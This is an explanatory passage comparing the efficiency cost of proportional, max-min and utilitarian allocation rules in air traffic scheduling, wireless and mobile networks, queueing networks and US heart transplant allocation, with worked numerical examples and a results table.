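Measuring delay in passenger-minutes instead of minutes more than triples the price of proportional fairness, although each airline's fair saving in minutes hardly changes. On 13 May, a minute of flight delay affected about 84 passengers on average at airlines 1 and 2 and about 135 at the other two. Dividing each airline's fair saving in passenger-minutes by its average number of passengers gives its original fair saving in minutes, to within 1.5%. This is expected from Nash's axiom of scale invariance, because counting passengers roughly multiplies each airline's utility by a constant.

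The utilitarian schedule does change when delay is measured in passenger-minutes, giving the whole saving on both days to the two airlines with more passengers per flight. The max-min schedule also changes, because it now equalises passenger-minutes. Airline 1's saving on 13 May rises from 967.5 minutes of flight delay to about 1,185, because its flights carry fewer people.

With two maxima 1.6 times as high as the other two, the exact bound of Cao and colleagues is 34.4%, and the looser bound that Bertsimas and colleagues used for comparison is 36.6%. The measured price of 22.7% is about two thirds of the exact bound, while the price for flight delay was about a quarter of its bound. A regulator aiming to keep the loss below 20% would have met that target with proportional fairness when counting flights but not when counting passengers.

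### Radio networks

Radunović and Le Boudec (2004), in *Rate Performance Objectives of Multihop Wireless Networks*, simulated small networks of 12 radio devices that communicate without a base station, placed at random on a square 100 metres wide. Six devices sent data to the other six, directly or through relays, and each sender's utility was its average data rate. Radunović and Le Boudec looked for the schedules, routes and transmission powers that were best under each rule, and averaged the results over many random layouts.

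When the devices could transmit at high power, the total was greatest when almost all the capacity went to a single sender, usually the one closest to its receiver. By contrast, Radunović and Le Boudec proved that max-min fairness always gives every sender in such a network the same rate if battery life does not limit transmission. The planner can always take a little capacity from one sender to raise another's rate, and so can remove any inequality. One sender with a very poor connection therefore lowers everyone else's rate to a similar level.

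At high power, the proportionally fair total was up to ten times the max-min total. Where the ratio reached ten, the price of max-min fairness must have been at least 90%, because the proportionally fair total cannot exceed the greatest total. Proportional fairness kept a roughly constant share of the greatest total as the power limit rose. At high power, α = 2 was almost as inefficient as max-min fairness, and α = 0.5 was almost as unequal as maximising the total.

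The price of proportional fairness can be large in this setting. Suppose six senders take turns, their receivers are 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 metres away, and the data rate falls with the cube of the distance. The second sender is 8 times slower than the first, and the last is 216 times slower. Proportional fairness gives the senders equal turns, and their total rate is 19.8% of the fastest sender's rate. The price is therefore 80.2%, compared with the crude bound of 83.3% for six players. Equal rates would lose 98.6%. Real networks can do better because pairs of devices that are far apart can transmit at the same time.

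The same paper explains why, as other researchers had observed, Wi-Fi stations all end up with roughly 1 megabit per second when one sends at 1 megabit per second and several others at 11. Radunović and Le Boudec showed that the standard access method, which gives every station the same chance to send a packet of the same size, implements max-min fairness when all stations send to one base station. The slow station takes 11 times as long to send each packet. With five fast stations and one slow one, and ignoring overheads, each station would get 0.69 megabits per second. The total would be 4.1 out of a possible 11, a loss of 62.5%. Proportional fairness would give each station a sixth of the time, for a total of 9.3 and a price of 15.2%.

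### The scheduler in mobile phone networks

According to TU Berlin's *Scheduling Algorithms*, every 3G, 4G and 5G mobile system has a proportionally fair scheduler. In each short time slot, the base station serves the user whose current possible rate is highest relative to their own recent average. In the long run this approximately maximises the sum of the logarithms of users' average rates.

The scheduler gains from fluctuations in radio signals. Suppose user 1's possible rate is 12 or 8 megabits per second, each half the time, and user 2's is independently 1.2 or 0.8. Alternating between them regardless of signal would give them average rates of 5 and 0.5. The proportionally fair scheduler serves the user with the good signal when the other's is bad, and otherwise alternates, which gives 5.5 and 0.55. Both users are 10% better off. Always serving user 1 still gives the greatest total,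 10, so the price falls from 45% to 39.5%.

If both users had rates of 12 or 8, the scheduler that maximises the total would also gain from the fluctuations. Both it and the proportionally fair scheduler would serve a user with a good signal whenever there was one, for a total of 11, so the price would be zero. *Scheduling and Capacity Estimation in LTE*, which models a 4G cell, finds that the scheduler that always serves the user with the strongest signal gains a great deal from having many users to choose from. Fluctuating signals can therefore raise the maximum total as well as the fair total, and the price in a real cell depends mainly on how much the users' average signals differ.

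### Networks in which users come and go

The calculations so far assume a fixed set of users who always have more data to send. In a real network, people start a download and leave when it finishes. *A Queueing Analysis of Max-Min Fairness, Proportional Fairness and Balanced Fairness* (Bonald, Massoulié and colleagues, 2006) compares these rules when users come and go at random. Balanced fairness is a related rule whose performance is easier to calculate.

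Under a broad class of fair rules, including proportional and max-min fairness, the number of unfinished transfers stays finite as long as demand on every link is below its capacity. The network then eventually delivers everything users ask for, so it carries the same total traffic under all these rules, and only the waiting times differ.

Maximising the total rate at each moment can deliver less traffic over time than a fair rule. For example, a line network has two links, each with a capacity of 1. Short transfers need half of each link's capacity on average, and long transfers, which cross both links, need another 30%. Each link has a load of 80%, so a fair rule can carry all the traffic. If the planner instead always maximises the current total and favours short transfers when there is a tie, long transfers move only when neither link has a short transfer waiting, which happens a quarter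 of the time (½ × ½). They need 30% of the time, so their queue grows without limit. Over a long period, this planner delivers 1.25 units of traffic per unit of time, and the fair planner delivers 1.3.

The price of fairness in this network is therefore negative when measured over a day instead of a moment and compared with the moment-by-moment utilitarian rule. The ranking of fair rules can also change. On a line network, proportional fairness achieves a greater total than max-min fairness when the set of users is fixed, but max-min fairness performs better when transfers arrive at random. In simulations of several simple networks, throughput differed little between the fair rules.

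### Heart transplants

Far more people need a donor heart than can get one. Hasankhani and Khademi (2022), in *Proportionally fair organ transplantation allocation rules*, tested several allocation rules with a simulation of the US transplant system. They used data from 2006 to 2014 and divided patients into 128 classes by age, blood type, severity of illness and whether they had an implanted heart pump. A patient's utility is the expected number of quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) after joining the waiting list, with or without a transplant. A QALY is a year of life scaled down for poor health.

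*Analysis of Allocation Rules for Heart Transplantation* (Hasankhani, 2020) reports the totals in days. The US rules in the table are the older version with three levels of urgency.

| Rule | Total, in millions of quality-adjusted days | Price | Expected days for the worst-off class | Share of hearts to the most urgent patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 165.1 | 0% | 115 | 18% |
| Proportionally fair | 160.5 | 2.8% | 119 | 29% |
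| Max-min fair | 156.0 | 5.5% | 133 | 41% |
| US rules | 152.4 | 7.7% | 117 | 49% |

Hasankhani puts the price of proportional fairness at around 2%, but it is 2.8% when calculated from the totals, or about 12,600 quality-adjusted life-years. The bound on the price is 83% for 128 players with equal maxima, but the classes' maxima differ, so only the crude bound of 99% strictly applies. Neither bound is useful to the planner in this problem.

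The proportionally fair rule adds only four days to the worst-off class's expected total compared with the utilitarian rule, while max-min fairness adds 18 days at twice the price of fairness. Max-min fairness therefore helps the worst-off patients more for each life-year lost. The proportionally fair rule mostly helps patients in the middle. It gives 56% of hearts to patients under 50, more than the utilitarian rule (51%) or the US rules (35%). Hasankhani connects this with the "fair innings" argument, which holds that younger patients have a stronger claim because they have not had the chance to live as long as older ones.

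Both fair rules achieve a higher total than the US rules. In air traffic, the proportionally fair schedule for 13 May had 8.4% less delay than the existing rule produced. In both cases, a regulator could have made the system more efficient by adopting a fair rule.

Another reason for the low price in the heart study is that much of a patient's utility is the time they would live without a transplant, which no rule can take away. In Hasankhani's example, there is one heart for two patients. The sicker one would live one year without it and two with it, and the healthier one three years without it and five with it. The proportionally fair lottery gives the sicker patient a 75% chance of the heart. Expected life-years total 5.25 instead of the possible 6, a price of 12.5%. If only the years added by the transplant counted, each patient would have a 50% chance, and the expected gain would be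 1.5 years instead of the possible 2, a price of 25%.

The air traffic study counts only savings relative to current practice. Measured the same way, the utilitarian rule for hearts gains 12.7 million days over the US rules and the proportionally fair rule gains 8.1 million, which is 36% less. That 36% is not the price of applying the logarithmic rule to the gains themselves, because changing the baseline also changes the fair allocation. But it shows that the 2.8% price for hearts is not comparable with the 6.6% for flights.

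### Why measured prices fall below the bounds

Cao and colleagues suggest using their exact bounds as a benchmark for estimates in particular fields. Compared with those bounds, the price was high for passenger delay and in the calculation with six radio senders, and low for flight delay and heart allocation.

Part of the explanation is that the worst cases need a particular mix of players, some who take few resources to serve and some who take many. The airlines were much more alike. Their flights competed for the same slots, and saving one airline a minute delayed the others by roughly a minute. Radio senders differ far more, because signals weaken quickly with distance.

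The choice of studies could also make the price look lower than it usually is. Bertsimas and colleagues included four airlines of similar size, and smaller carriers would have made the maximum utilities less equal. They describe the two days they studied as representative but do not explain how they chose them. People who propose a fair rule also have a reason to present cases with small losses. However, Radunović and Le Boudec recommended proportional fairness in a setting where the loss can be very large, because the alternatives were worse.

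In the air traffic data, the choice of utility mattered much more than the choice of day. The price of proportional fairness differed by 1.4 percentage points between the two days and by 16 points between the flight and passenger measures of delay. A good estimate of the typical price would need many randomly chosen days, all the airlines that used the airspace, and results for both measures.
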